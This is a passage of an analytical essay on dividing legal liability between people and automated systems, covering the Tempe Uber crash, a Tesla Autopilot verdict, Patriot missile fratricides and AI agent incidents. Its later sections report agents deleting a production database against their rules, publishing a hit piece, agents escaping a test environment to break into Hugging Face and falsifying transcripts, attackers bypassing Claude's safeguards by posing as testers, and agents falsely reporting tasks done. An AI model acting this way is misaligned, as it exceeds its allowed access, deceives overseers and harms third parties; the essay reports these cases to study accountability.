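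| Time before impact | Automated system | Operator |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 6 seconds | Drives at about 44 mph | Looks down |
| 5.6 seconds | Detects Herzberg and classifies her as a vehicle | Looking down |
| 5.2 to 2.7 seconds | Switches between "vehicle" and "unknown object" | Looking down |
| 2.6 seconds | Classifies her as a stationary bicycle | Looking down |
| 1.5 seconds | Plans to steer around an unknown object | Looking down |
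| 1.2 seconds | Predicts a collision and suppresses braking for one second | Looking down |
| About 1 second | Still suppressing braking | Looks up |
| 0.2 seconds | Sounds an alarm and begins a gradual slowdown | Looking at the road |
| 0.02 seconds | Disengages because the operator is steering | Starts to steer |

The system never classified Herzberg as a pedestrian, because its design did not account for people crossing outside a crosswalk. Each time it reclassified her, it also discarded her earlier positions, so it could not detect that she was walking into the car's path.

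Uber had added the one-second suppression because it worried that false alarms would make the car brake violently. The operator was supposed to take over during that second, but the system did not alert her when the suppression began. After that second, the system would brake hard only if this would avoid the collision altogether. Otherwise it would slow gently and sound an alarm, which it did when the car was about 12 feet from Herzberg.

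Uber had also switched off the Volvo's own collision warning and emergency braking during automated driving, partly because the two sets of radars might interfere with each other. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of Herzberg's movements, and its emergency braking avoided her in 17 and cut the impact speed to below 10 mph in the other three. The simulations assumed that the sensors worked ideally, but in a track test by Thatcham Research, a British organisation, the standard car also either avoided a dummy pedestrian or slowed down a great deal before hitting it.

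The operator's inattention still mattered. The NTSB calculated that an attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to see Herzberg and start to respond. While the car was moving, Vasquez spent 34% of the time looking down towards the bottom of the centre console, once for 26.5 seconds without a break. Video service records show that her account was streaming a television programme throughout the trip.

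The automated system was driving, Vasquez could have stopped it at any time, and for one second the system delayed its response so that she could act, without alerting her. "Level 4" describes only the first of these facts. A rule that assigned responsibility to whoever was driving at the moment of impact would be even worse, because it would pick Vasquez, who had technically taken over 0.02 seconds before.

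### Who answered for the Tempe crash

About five months before the crash, Uber reduced the crew of each test car from two people to one. Its cameras could show whether operators were watching the road, but supervisors rarely looked at the recordings. The few checks they made between April 2017 and February 2018 caught 18 operators breaking the company's phone policy, and Uber dismissed nine of them and retrained the rest. Investigators found no evidence that anyone had reviewed Vasquez's recordings before the crash, although she had completed the route 73 times in autonomous mode.

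The NTSB named the operator's failure to monitor the road as the probable cause. It listed Uber's weak risk assessment and oversight, Herzberg's decision to cross there, and Arizona's lax supervision of testing as contributing factors. These findings do not apportion legal fault, and US law bars using NTSB reports in damages lawsuits over the accidents they describe.

Prosecutors charged Vasquez, the backup driver, with negligent homicide but did not charge Uber. Polk (2019), the attorney for a neighbouring county, had written in March 2019 that there was "no basis for criminal liability" for Uber, in a one-page letter that gives no reasons. In 2023 Vasquez pleaded guilty to the lesser offence of endangerment and received three years of supervised probation, according to NHPR's *Backup driver of an autonomous Uber pleads guilty to endangerment* (2023). Her lawyers maintained that she had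 been looking at a work messaging app and that the television programme was playing on another phone. They also argued that Uber should share the blame for sending her out without a second employee. The prosecutor replied that she had "one job and one job only".

A criminal outcome is weak evidence about how to divide a civil loss, because crimes have stricter requirements than negligence. Uber settled with Herzberg's husband and daughter soon after the crash, so no jury assigned percentages of fault. Still, Interface's proposal for AI agents would move liability towards the developer at level 4, whereas the only person convicted in Tempe was the safety driver, whom a level 4 system is not supposed to need.

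### A jury divides a level 2 crash

A jury assigned percentages of responsibility in *Benavides v. Tesla*. On April 25, 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S in Key Largo, Florida, with Autopilot, a level 2 feature. He bent down to look for a phone he had dropped, and the car went through an intersection at about 62 mph (Claims Journal, *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash*, 2026). According to the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida, it hit a parked Chevrolet Tahoe, which struck two people. The crash killed Naibel Benavides Leon and seriously injured Dillon Angulo.

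There was plenty of evidence against the driver. McGee had repeatedly set off Autopilot's inattention warnings, according to Marquette Law School's *Tesla to Face Jury Trial over Autopilot Defects*. Tesla also argued that his foot was on the accelerator, which overrode the car's control of its speed.

The plaintiffs suing Tesla argued that Autopilot should not have worked on a road it was not designed for, that it monitored drivers too loosely, and that its name and publicity led people to trust it too much. The NTSB had already listed "Autopilot" among the brand names that can confuse the public about how automated a car is. The judge found that a reasonable jury could accept the main design-defect claims.

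Marquette Law School (2025) reports that in August 2025 the jury found McGee 67% responsible and Tesla 33%. Tesla's share of the compensatory damages was $19.5 million for Benavides Leon's estate and $23.1 million for Angulo, which implies total compensatory damages of about $129 million. The jury added $200 million in punitive damages, so most of what Tesla owes is punishment for its own conduct and does not depend on the 33%.

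The jurors had no autonomy metric and reached their percentages by weighing what the driver and the company had each done. The crude formula from earlier, the system's level divided by the top level, would have made Tesla's share two-fifths, or about $52 million, fairly close to the $42.6 million they chose. But in the first trial over a fatal crash linked to Autopilot, where the driver had been drinking, the jury found that Tesla bore no blame. The formula would have given 40% there too, since the feature was level 2 in both cases. The verdicts differed because of the facts about the people and the design.

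The percentages may be overturned on appeal. Tesla appealed after the trial judge refused in February 2026 to set the verdict aside or order a new trial. On July 9, Florida's attorney general, joined by those of Alabama and Georgia, asked the appeals court to reverse the judgment or at least limit the punitive award to three times the compensatory damages, according to Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla's $243M Autopilot crash verdict*. If the multiple applied to Tesla's share of the compensatory damages, the limit would be about $128 million. Business groups object to holding Tesla liable at all, because they think it would oblige carmakers to adopt features that are not standard in the industry. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Benavides v. Tesla Inc* (2026) still listed the appeal as pending in August.

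### An order to get ready

The drivers in these two cases could at least have looked at the road. The crews of the US Army's Patriot missile batteries in 2003 had formal authority over their weapons but often lacked the time or information to use it.

The Patriot missile system needs an operator's authorisation to fire in semi-automatic mode, but in automatic mode it fires unless an operator stops it. During the invasion of Iraq, Patriot units shot down two friendly aircraft, which made up 18% of the system's engagements according to the U.S. Army Research Laboratory.

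The first was a British Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait. The system classified it as an Iraqi anti-radar missile, and the battery's crew had 60 seconds to decide whether to fire, according to The Times' *Tornado crew shot down after friend or foe system failed* (2004). The aircraft's identification equipment had failed. The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so its crew could not see the wider air traffic. They fired, killing both airmen. A US military task force quoted by MIT Technology Review found that the operating procedure was "largely automatic" and that the Army had trained operators to trust the software.

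Commanders responded by keeping the launchers on standby, so that someone would check again before anything could fire. According to Hawley (2017) in *Patriot Wars*, radar interference then produced a false track of a ballistic missile, and the tactical director at battalion headquarters ordered the launchers to ready, intending only to prepare. But the batteries were still in automatic mode, so the first available launcher fired. There was no ballistic missile, and the interceptor hit a US Navy F-18, killing the pilot.

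This weapon nominally had a human check, and the director did give the order that released the missile. But he either did not know or did not remember what his order would do. An investigator who asked only whether a person had approved the launch would therefore learn almost nothing about control.

Hawley, an engineering psychologist who studied both incidents for the Army, concludes that an automated system operated by a badly trained crew is in practice fully automated. He had warned in 1992 about relying on the automatic mode, so he has some stake in that conclusion, but the F-18 case supports it well. His conclusion also implies that the same weapon in the same mode can be under human control with one crew and not with another. The "operator-supervised" category in the Pentagon's later directive depends on the weapon's design, so it would not distinguish between the two crews.

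### The moral crumple zone

An Army board recommended a reprimand for the tactical director because he had not stopped the missile after launch. Hawley thinks this was unfair and reflected hindsight, since the crews had done what the Army trained them to do.

In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish argues that the human nearest to an automated system can absorb the blame for its failure, even with little control over what happened. She compares this to the way a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash, except that the crumple zone protects the people inside the car, while the human protects the technology and the organisation behind it. Her examples include the Three Mile Island nuclear accident and the crash of Air France Flight 447, where attention focused more on the operators' errors than on the systems that had confused them.

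The F-18 case fits this description closely, but the Tempe case fits it only in part. Vasquez was the only person convicted, and Uber had removed a colleague, a warning system and an emergency brake that might have made up for her lapse. But she could have prevented the collision by doing her job, so she had some real control.

The other two cases fit badly. US Central Command concluded that the crew who shot down the Tornado had acted within their procedures, according to *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004). The British defence minister's report blamed a "system error", though it also mentioned inexperienced troops who relied heavily on technology (both quoted in The Register, 2004). In *Benavides* the jury put two-thirds of the blame on the driver, but his conduct could justify that share, and the jury also held the company partly responsible.

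The moral crumple zone is therefore a risk, but it does not occur in every case. It is a particular danger for a scheme based on levels, because a developer can use the label as an excuse, saying that its product was only level 2 and that the human had therefore agreed to catch every mistake. The employee in the solvent case would be in this position if the agent had sent the $45,000 order for approval as one purchase. The employee's approval would then be on record, even if it came after hundreds of sound recommendations and the screen did not mention that the product was hazardous.

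### How well people supervise

Whether it is fair to hold a supervisor responsible for monitoring automation depends partly on how well people can do it. According to the NTSB's review of the research, people are very poor at monitoring automation for failures, and they get worse as failures become rarer.

An experiment by Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993) suggests how large the effect can be. Participants steered and managed fuel in a simple flight simulation while an automated system watched the engine gauges, and they had to notice when it missed a fault. They caught 82% of its failures when its reliability kept changing, but only 33% when its reliability was constant. They did much better when monitoring was their only task, so the result is not a fixed limit on human attention.

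In 2024 the US Insurance Institute for Highway Safety reported on 14 people who had each driven a Tesla on real roads for a month. They covered over 12,000 miles with Autopilot on and triggered 3,858 attention warnings. With practice they let fewer warnings escalate, but around the time of the warnings they also did more things unrelated to driving. They seem to have learned how to stop the warnings as much as how to watch the road. Fourteen people in one model of car is a small sample, and the study did not measure crashes.

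Taking back control is a separate skill. Eriksson and Stanton (2017) asked 26 people using an automated car in a motorway simulator to resume driving when there was no emergency. They took between 1.9 and 25.7 seconds. People react faster when they see danger, so these times do not show how long an emergency takeover needs. But the spread suggests that a single allowance, such as ten seconds, would be longer than some drivers need and too short for others.

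If the ten rejected orders in the solvent case were the only bad ones, 97.5% of the agent's recommendations were sound, and according to this research, a reviewer who sees that many good ones tends to stop checking. However, the employee was under no time pressure, and a purchase order stays on the screen until somebody deals with it. People may therefore review purchases better than the findings about drivers and radar crews suggest.

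### Low labels and late handovers

A company can gain from a label that understates what its system does. In 2020 Tesla told California's regulator that its feature for driving on city streets was level 2, or "partial automation", which kept it outside the state's rules for testing autonomous vehicles. The classification was defensible because Tesla required drivers to supervise, but the feature was meant to handle turns, traffic lights and junctions, which is far more than most people would expect from that label.

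Putting a person in the driver's seat can also reduce what a developer has to report. Under an order that Arizona's governor issued 17 days before the Tempe crash, developers had to give the state a written statement about safety only if they tested cars with nobody inside. Uber submitted nothing because its cars had operators, but the operator in the Tempe crash provided little protection.

The timing of a handover could also be used to obscure who was in control. In 2022 the US road safety regulator, NHTSA, described 16 crashes in which Teslas using Autopilot had hit stationary emergency or roadworks vehicles. On average, Autopilot disengaged less than a second before impact. This does not prove manipulation, since a system may disengage because it has detected the obstacle late or because the driver has braked. But if only the state at impact counted, any car in which Autopilot had just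 disengaged would be classed as under human control.

NHTSA's 2021 crash-reporting order counted a crash if the automation had been in use at any time in the 30 seconds before it. Tesla used five seconds for its own published safety figures, so a crash 12 seconds after a feature switched off would count only under NHTSA's rule. With the longer window, disengaging at the last moment doesn't keep a crash out of the count. But the rule doesn't settle fault, because a crash counts even if the driver took over 25 seconds earlier on a clear road and had plenty of time to respond. The order also required reports of more kinds of crashes for levels 3 to 5 than for level 2, so a system's stated level affected what the public learned about its crashes.

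An AI agent could also hand over control late. If the purchasing agent had placed nine of the solvent orders by itself and then asked the employee to approve the tenth, the log would show that a human approved the final step, even though $40,500 of solvent was already on its way.

### Misused labels or a useless scale?

A defender of levels can answer that none of these cases counts against the scale itself. The Tempe car was correctly labelled, since a feature designed for level 4 keeps that level under a test driver. Uber's mistake was relying on one person and not checking on her. Autopilot was correctly labelled too, and the jury put most of the fault on the driver, as one would expect at level 2. The Patriot batteries were in automatic mode, and the accident happened because the tactical director lost track of that.

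A defender of the levels can add that the labels help expose what went wrong. People who know that level 2 requires constant supervision can ask why Tesla's design let drivers look away so easily. They can also ask why Uber removed the backups if they know that the Tempe car was not yet a finished level 4 product.

This is a good defence of levels as a description of each party's job. But the defender blames staffing, training and design, which the level leaves out, and so partly concedes that a level is not evidence of who was in control. And if the developer chose a level that gives the human a job people are known to do badly, that choice is part of the developer's conduct, and a jury should be able to count it as a fault.

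### What would settle the matter

Three cases cannot show how often labels mislead, especially as people study these accidents because they went so wrong. Crash reports cannot either, because they omit the times a supervisor noticed a problem and stepped in.

A better test would start with a large random sample of moments when an automated system made a serious mistake, whether or not anyone was hurt. For each one, researchers would need the stated level, the time between the first visible sign of trouble and the last chance to act, what the human could see, and what training that person had. Raters who did not know the level would then judge whether a careful person could have prevented harm. If the answer was usually yes at level 2 and usually no at level 4, there would be strong support for the view that stated levels show who was in control. If the answers varied as much within each level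 as between levels, courts should ignore the stated level once they have the other facts.

For AI agents, part of this would be easy to test. The building company could add 40 plainly unsuitable orders to the employee's queue over a year and cancel any that were approved before they reached a supplier. An employee who rejected 36 of them would have real control over large purchases, while one who rejected two would not, even though the agent's approval step and official level would be the same in both cases. The test would not cover orders below $5,000, which never enter the queue.

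## Whether an agent's autonomy can be established after harm

Investigators could describe the last six seconds in Tempe because the car had recorded what its system detected and a camera had recorded what the operator did. With an AI agent, a court has more to reconstruct, including what people told the agent to do, what its access allowed, and what it did that nobody had asked for. Several companies may each hold part of the record, and the injured person usually holds none of it.

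Victims and investigators tried this kind of reconstruction after four incidents in 2025 and 2026. They could often show that an agent had acted without direction, but that rarely settled who should have prevented the harm.

### The deleted database at PocketOS

The deletion of PocketOS's database on April 24, 2026 is unusually well documented because the company's founder, Jer Crane, published an account the next day, *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*. The agent was the coding tool Cursor, running Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6. It was doing routine work in a staging environment, a separate copy of the system for testing, when it tried to fix a login problem by deleting a storage volume at Railway, the company's cloud provider. The agent's rules prohibited destructive commands that the user had not requested.

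The agent used an access token that PocketOS had created only for adding and removing web domains. But Railway's tokens weren't restricted by task, so this one could also delete the live database. Railway kept the backups in the same volume, and PocketOS's newest copy elsewhere was three months old. The next morning, car rental firms that used PocketOS's software had customers at the counter and no record of their bookings. Tom's Hardware later reported that Railway had recovered the data.

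Nobody seriously disputes how autonomous the agent was when it carried out the deletion. No person approved it, and nobody could have stopped it in the nine seconds it took. The disagreement is about the companies' responsibility. Crane blames Cursor, which advertised guardrails against destructive actions, and Railway, which gave no warning of how powerful the token was. Railway's *Undoable volume deletes* (2026) describes the token as long-lived, with access to the whole account, and says the agent found it on a developer's machine. Both descriptions can be true, but Crane's suggests that the mistake with the token was Railway's, while Railway's suggests it was PocketOS's.

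The measures of causal contribution don't help much here. PocketOS could have prevented the deletion by storing the token elsewhere, Cursor by blocking the command, and Railway by requiring confirmation. Since any one of these steps would have been enough, Chockler and Halpern's measure gives each company a degree of responsibility of 1, and the Shapley value gives each a third. The results would be the same even if a hundred customers had already warned Railway about the problem.

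Each company's prior knowledge is more informative. On April 13, another Railway customer lost a volume, apparently in the same way. In the support thread *Postgress volume lost*, a Railway employee explained that deletions through the API, the interface that programs use, were immediate and permanent, as the documentation stated. The 48-hour recovery window applied only to deletions made through the website's dashboard. This could support a plaintiff's claim that Railway knew about the danger, or Railway's defense that it had warned its customers.

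Railway has since extended the 48-hour window to the API. That change suggests the precaution was feasible, but a US court would probably not admit it as proof of carelessness. Rule 407 of the Federal Rules of Evidence generally excludes evidence of later safety improvements for that purpose, so that companies aren't afraid to make them.

The agent's "confession" is weaker evidence than it looks. When Crane asked why it had deleted the volume, the agent wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only the staging environment, and it listed the rules it had broken. But it wrote this from a conversation that already contained the rules and the command, so another model given the same conversation could have written much the same thing. Any reasoning the agent produced before it sent the command would be better evidence of what it had assumed.

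### Who directed the attack on a software maintainer?

In February 2026, an agent calling itself MJ Rathbun proposed a change to matplotlib, a widely used library for drawing charts. Willison (2026) recounts that Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer maintainer, rejected the change, and that the agent replied with a link to a blog post accusing Shambaugh of prejudice. It was unclear whether the agent had acted alone.

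Shambaugh examined the agent's records on GitHub, the site that hosts the code. According to The Shamblog's *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, the agent was active day and night for 59 hours and published the attack eight hours in. This is good evidence that software carried out most of the activity. It doesn't rule out a private message from the person running the agent, because GitHub records only what the agent did on GitHub.

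The operator later came forward anonymously and called the project a social experiment. The operator's messages to the agent were short, such as "you respond, dont ask me", and the operator denied ordering the attack or reading it before publication. One line of the operator's statement reads "I did tell it what to say or how to respond". The operator presumably meant "did not", since the line appears between two denials, but nobody else can check this without the messages.

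In The Shamblog, Shambaugh estimates a 75% chance that the agent acted without direction, 20% that the operator ordered or approved the attack, and 5% that a human posing as an AI wrote it. These are probabilities of what happened, not shares of responsibility. On this evidence, a plaintiff could not show that the operator more likely than not ordered the attack. But the plaintiff might not need to, because it may be careless to give an agent a public blog and tell it to respond without asking, whatever it goes on to write. Proof of an order would matter more for punitive damages.

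The agent's instructions were also hard to reconstruct. A file that set its personality included the line "Don't stand down", but the agent could edit this file, and the operator did not know when the line had appeared. If the operator wrote it, the operator had configured an aggressive agent. If the agent wrote it, the case is stronger against the developer of OpenClaw, the software the agent ran on, for letting agents rewrite their own instructions. A dated history of the file could have settled who wrote the line.

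The remaining evidence was scattered because the operator had switched between models from several providers, so no single company had the full record. Some of it was soon lost when the operator deleted the virtual machine and the server the agent had used, according to Slashdot's *Hit Piece-Writing AI Deleted. But Is This a Warning About AI-Generated Harassment?* (2026).

### What "80–90%" of an espionage campaign means

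In November 2025, Anthropic announced that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used Claude Code to attack about thirty organisations, a few of them successfully. The company estimated that AI had carried out 80–90% of the campaign and that people were needed at perhaps four to six critical decision points in each operation. An expert might want to present this kind of figure to a jury.

The percentage describes who did the hands-on work. But people chose the targets, built the system that directed Claude, and got around its safeguards by pretending to be security testers. They also approved the main steps, such as moving from gathering information to breaking in. An employee who spends five minutes deciding to commit fraud and has an assistant type for an hour has done about 8% of the work, but nobody would hold the employee only 8% responsible.

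An agent's share of the work can also change when nobody's conduct has become better or worse. Suppose the attackers did 10 hours of work and Claude did the equivalent of 40, or 80% of the total. If Claude had examined twice as many computers and found nothing on the extra ones, it would have done the equivalent of 80 hours and its share would have been 89%, even though the attackers would have made the same decisions. Anthropic also reported that Claude often overstated its findings and sometimes invented data, so some of the work counted in its share was worthless.

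The figure is still useful for judging what developers should foresee and monitor, because it suggests that a small group can now run a campaign that would once have needed a larger team. But it depends on Anthropic's records, which count requests to its own service. Anthropic has much less information about planning that took place elsewhere, and the people's share of the responsibility comes mostly from that planning.

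### Why OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face

The fullest record of agents causing harm comes from July 2026, when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets. OpenAI was testing the agents' hacking ability and, as KQED explains, had told them to hack, but not to leave the test environment or enter another company's servers.

Two staff members of METR and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI investigating the agents' behaviour (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*). They had about 1,300 transcripts, including the reasoning the agents wrote as they worked, and more than 70,000 messages and files the agents had exchanged. They found that about 1,200 agents had communicated on a message board OpenAI had not authorised, and that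 about 700 of these took part in the attack.

The transcripts affected what investigators could conclude about motive. Hugging Face's investigation indicated that the intruders wanted answers to the test, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). Wijk and colleagues, who could read the agents' reasoning, found that the agents mainly wanted to learn how the automated scoring worked. Greenblatt (2026), summarizing the findings, lists the search for particular solutions among the other reasons. A victim's records can show what an intruder took, but the developer is likely to have the best evidence of why the intruder took it.

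The investigators could also trace some of the coordination. One agent handed out work to many others, and nine of 30 randomly sampled agents had received assignments from it, directly or through another agent. No human directed these nine, but they weren't entirely self-directed. Scoring each agent's autonomy would require deciding whether instructions from another agent count as outside control or as part of the system's own behaviour. The choice doesn't matter for liability here, since OpenAI ran all the agents, but it would if two companies' agents had worked together.

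Even this record had flaws. Agents had falsified parts of roughly 7% of the transcripts, although the falsifications Wijk and colleagues found were all small-scale. A small fraction of the relevant activity was missing from the data. The material was far too long for three people to read, so they relied heavily on AI agents that were often unreliable. They couldn't run the main model again because OpenAI had deactivated it and restricted access to it.

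More importantly for a court, the investigation covered only how the agents behaved, reasoned and collaborated. It did not cover whether OpenAI's safeguards were adequate or examine the earlier incidents in training, although OpenAI has said that agents had been using unauthorised message boards since May. OpenAI could also redact non-public information, though the investigators say that, except where they noted otherwise, it removed nothing important to their conclusions. The investigators produced good evidence about what the agents were trying to do, but were not asked to decide whether OpenAI had been careless.

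### What California says OpenAI should have foreseen

California's lawsuit focuses on that second issue. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, filed on November 16, 2026, calls the attack "entirely foreseeable". It alleges that OpenAI knew its models could behave unpredictably and destructively, deliberately removed protections while testing them, and used a test environment with exploitable flaws. It also alleges that in the weeks before the attack, OpenAI ignored or missed signs that agents had already escaped. OpenAI says it learned of the attack only when Hugging Face reported it.

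According to Xinhua, the complaint also alleges that OpenAI acknowledged to investigators more than 80 incidents in which it had lost control of agents during testing, but publicly disclosed only 27. If the state can prove this, the number of earlier incidents will be far better evidence of foreseeability than any measure of how independently the 700 agents acted. A court would still have to consider how similar those incidents were to the one in this case, because fifty cases of an agent using too much computing power would give less warning of a break-in than two cases of an agent entering another company's systems.

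The state has yet to prove these allegations. OpenAI has said it is isolating its test environments better, restricting internet access further and adding monitoring. As with Railway, those changes don't prove that its earlier precautions were careless.

California alleges that OpenAI knew the agents were unpredictable and should therefore have contained and watched them more carefully. On this argument, a company could not excuse itself by saying that its agents were too autonomous for it to foresee what they would do. This is consistent with the state's ban on the defence that an AI system caused the harm autonomously. The state is asking for court orders, repayment of improperly obtained money and penalties of $2,500 per violation for each defendant, so the court does not have to divide a loss between several parties.

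### When researchers have the logs

In *Agents of Chaos*, Shapira, Wendler and colleagues (2026) caused agents to fail under controlled conditions and published the full chat log, so their study is a useful test of whether better records would solve these problems.

In one study, six agents each had their own virtual machine, email account, long-term memory and place in group chats. Each agent had an owner, but other people could talk to it too. Over two weeks, twenty researchers used the agents and tried to make them misbehave. The agents obeyed people who weren't their owners, disclosed sensitive information and carried out destructive commands. The researchers describe eleven such cases, along with several attempts that failed.

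In one dispute over keeping information in an email confidential, the agent had no tool for deleting emails, so it disabled its whole email program and did not properly check whether the sensitive information was gone. A jury with the complete log would know who asked for what and which command the agent ran. It would still have to decide whether the person who made the request should have expected this, whether the owner was careless to allow unrestricted commands, and whether the developer should have made the agent ask first.

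The agents were not very autonomous. Humans initiated most of their actions, and the agents usually asked for detailed instructions even after their owners had told them to act independently. Shapira and colleagues place them at level 2 on a scale from 0 to 5, because they could carry out subtasks but couldn't reliably recognise when to hand a task back to a person. Their broad permissions still allowed them to do serious damage. A rule that shifted liability to the developer only at high levels of autonomy would put most of the responsibility in this case on the owner, including any responsibility for the agent's failure to recognise its limits.

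The study also shows why a court can't rely on an agent's log alone. In several cases, agents reported that they had finished a task when the computer's state showed they hadn't. People could also mislead an agent about who they were, so a log entry showing an instruction from "the owner" might record only a display name. An investigator would have to compare the agent's reports with the system's records and check the identity of whoever gave each instruction.

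### Cars have recorders

The rules for crash recorders in cars might be a model for a better system. Under US regulations, a car with an event data recorder must save crash data in a standard format, including the car's speed and whether the driver was braking in the last five seconds before impact. In December 2024, NHTSA decided to extend that period to 20 seconds. Manufacturers must also ensure that investigators can buy or license a tool to read the data. For cars with automated lane keeping, a United Nations regulation requires another recorder, which records when the system switches on or off, when it signals the driver to take over and when the driver overrides it.

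An agent's log can be much more detailed than a car recorder's data. It may contain every instruction, every action and pages of written reasoning, while the recorder can't show why the driver looked away. But several of the recorder's features have no equivalent for agents.

A crash is a sudden physical event, so the recorder can detect it and save the preceding seconds. In the solvent case, nothing unusual happened when the agent placed its ten orders, and the burn came later, in a building the agent could not observe. Twenty seconds of records would also be far too short, because the company may have set the $5,000 limit a year earlier. An agent's records therefore have to cover a long time, and someone has to keep them before knowing whether they will matter.

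A driver also can't normally change what a car's recorder saves. Some agents can alter files on the computers they use, and agents at Hugging Face altered some of their action logs, though not the ones the investigators relied on. A record is more trustworthy if the agent can't write to it, or if another company holds a copy. In the solvent case, the suppliers would have their own records of the orders, which neither the agent nor the building company could change.

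Finally, one device holds most of the data about a car crash, but with an agent, the deployer may hold the instructions, the company that runs the model may hold the reasoning, and a dozen websites may hold records of the actions. In Brinsa's example, a user asks an agent to deal with a customer's complaint. The user wants a draft, but the company has connected the agent to its outgoing email, and the developer has set it to send messages without confirmation. If the agent sends private information to the customer, no single party will be able to explain why from its own records.

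### What the law requires companies to record

No general US law requires a business to log what its purchasing agent does. The duty to preserve records usually begins when a party should expect a lawsuit, and it applies to records that already exist. Rule 37(e) of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure lets a federal court tell jurors to presume that lost electronic records were unfavourable to the party that lost them, but only if that party intended to deprive the other side of them. A company that never kept a log does not risk this instruction, because no existing record was lost.

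This discourages companies from keeping records, because a careful company that records everything gives the plaintiff evidence of every mistake. A company that keeps no log also takes some risk, since jurors may think that running an agent without one was itself negligent, and the company will find it harder to prove that the developer was at fault. But a clear duty to keep records would be better than relying on these risks.

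The European Union imposes such a duty for some systems. Its AI Act requires "high-risk" AI systems to be able to record events automatically, and providers and deployers must keep the logs under their control for at least six months. An ordinary purchasing agent would probably not count as high-risk, since that category covers uses such as recruitment, credit scoring and policing. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed postponing these rules, which were due to apply from August 2026.

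Keeping logs for six months may not be enough in any case. Under the EU's new product liability rules, an injured person generally has three years to sue after learning about the damage, the defect and who is responsible, so the logs could lawfully be deleted before they sue. The presumption that a product is defective if the defendant fails to disclose evidence would help only if the defendant had disobeyed a court order to disclose it.

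Incident reporting is a separate duty that mainly benefits governments. California requires the largest developers of frontier models to report critical safety incidents to the state, usually within 15 days, but the public has no right to see those reports. The law would not give the cleaner a copy of the purchasing agent's settings. METR, according to The Decoder, wants AI companies to log agent misbehaviour systematically and investigate the most serious cases, ideally with independent researchers. That would give injured people better evidence of what developers could foresee, provided they could obtain it.

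### The records that would resolve the solvent case

A useful record would cover the agent's instructions, permissions, approvals and actions, its model version, and any configuration changes. In the solvent case, each would be evidence on a different question.

| Record | Probable holder | What it would establish |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Instructions | Company and developer | Whether anyone asked for $45,000 of solvent, or told the agent to treat related orders as one purchase |
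| Permissions | Company and developer | Whether the agent could buy hazardous goods, and whether a limit on total spending was available |
| Approvals | Company | What the employee saw when reviewing large orders, and whether anyone received an alert about the small ones |
| Actions and reasoning | Developer, company running the model, suppliers | When the agent placed the ten orders, and why it split them |
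| Model version | Developer | Whether an expert is testing the same agent that placed the orders |
| Configuration changes | Company and developer | Who applied the limit to single orders, and when |

The case could change considerably depending on why the agent split the purchase. The agent appears to have been avoiding the approval step, but if the supplier's website accepted no more than $4,500 of solvent per order, the agent might have split the purchase just to complete it. In that case, testing for attempts to get round spending limits might not have revealed the problem. If the agent's reasoning before the first order mentioned the approval limit but not the website's, the cleaner would have a much stronger argument that the developer should have caught this in testing. If nobody kept the reasoning, the supplier's rules would be the next best evidence.

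The configuration history is probably the most valuable record, because the shares of responsibility depend so much on who controlled the spending limit. Usage statistics for the quarter would add little.

Some of the most important evidence would be outside the agent's log. Suppose the log is complete and, based on it, a jury would assign the developer 40% of the fault. The cleaner's lawyer then obtains the developer's support records, which include complaints from three other customers about split orders. The jury might now assign the developer 70%, making it liable for $90,000 more. An email in which the building company's safety manager asked for a limit on hazardous goods could instead lower the developer's share.

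A complete set of records would therefore leave the jury much less to guess about, but it would still have to judge what a reasonable developer would have tested and what limit a reasonable company would have set. The jury would also need evidence from outside the purchasing system. If someone left a drum of solvent open in a corridor and didn't warn the cleaner, the company's fault might lie mainly in how it stored the solvent, and someone could have made the same mistake even if the employee had approved the purchase.

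## Whether blame follows autonomy in people's judgments

Even with complete records, a jury would still set the percentages of responsibility, influenced partly by jurors' ordinary sense of who caused what. That sense also affects the law more directly, because decisions on legal causation often rest on common sense, as Carro and Lagnado (2026) point out in *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*. If jurors already hold people less responsible when an agent is more autonomous, an autonomy score would quantify a judgment they already make. If they don't, a lawyer who offers a score is trying to change how they judge.

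Experiments can show how people divide responsibility, but not whether they divide it fairly. Mock jurors could agree because they share a bias. In the ResQu experiments, people's ratings of their own contribution followed the measured shares closely, but those people had just done the task, whereas jurors only hear about it.

### Who chose to hack the bank

Carro and Lagnado gave people in the UK and US a short story in which a general-purpose AI system hacks hundreds of accounts at an invented bank. There were three versions:

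- *Low agency*: a user, Henry Brown, tells the AI system to make money by breaking into the accounts.
- *Medium agency*: Brown asks it to "generate money quickly", and it decides by itself to hack the bank.
- *High agency*: Brown only mentions that he wants money for a political campaign. The AI system starts seeking power and hacks the bank to get funds.

Between 52 and 56 people read each version. They rated how much Brown and the AI system had each caused the losses, on a scale from 0 to 100. With low agency, they rated Brown at 82 and the AI system at 62.2. With medium agency the order reversed, with Brown at 50.9 and the AI system at 79.5. The ratings were similar with high agency, at 48 for Brown and 78.1 for the AI system. Ratings of blame followed the same pattern.

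People therefore seem to respond to who chose the harmful means, not to each increase in autonomy. Brown chose the crime in the first version, and the AI system chose it in the other two. Whether the system had also chosen the goal made little difference. If this is right, one step on a ten-level autonomy scale would match a change in people's judgments, and most of the others would not.

The evidence has two weaknesses. In the low-agency story, Brown is malicious and orders a crime, so his high rating may reflect his guilt more than the AI system's lack of freedom. Also, so few people read each version that the experiment could have missed a real difference of up to about ten points between medium and high agency.

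### Swapping the roles

In a further experiment with 160 people, Carro and Lagnado had the AI system give the instruction and Brown do the hacking.

| Instruction | Who gave it | Who hacked the bank | Human's causal rating | AI system's causal rating |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hack the bank | Human | AI system | 82 | 62.2 |
| Hack the bank | AI system | Human | 84.4 | 56.3 |
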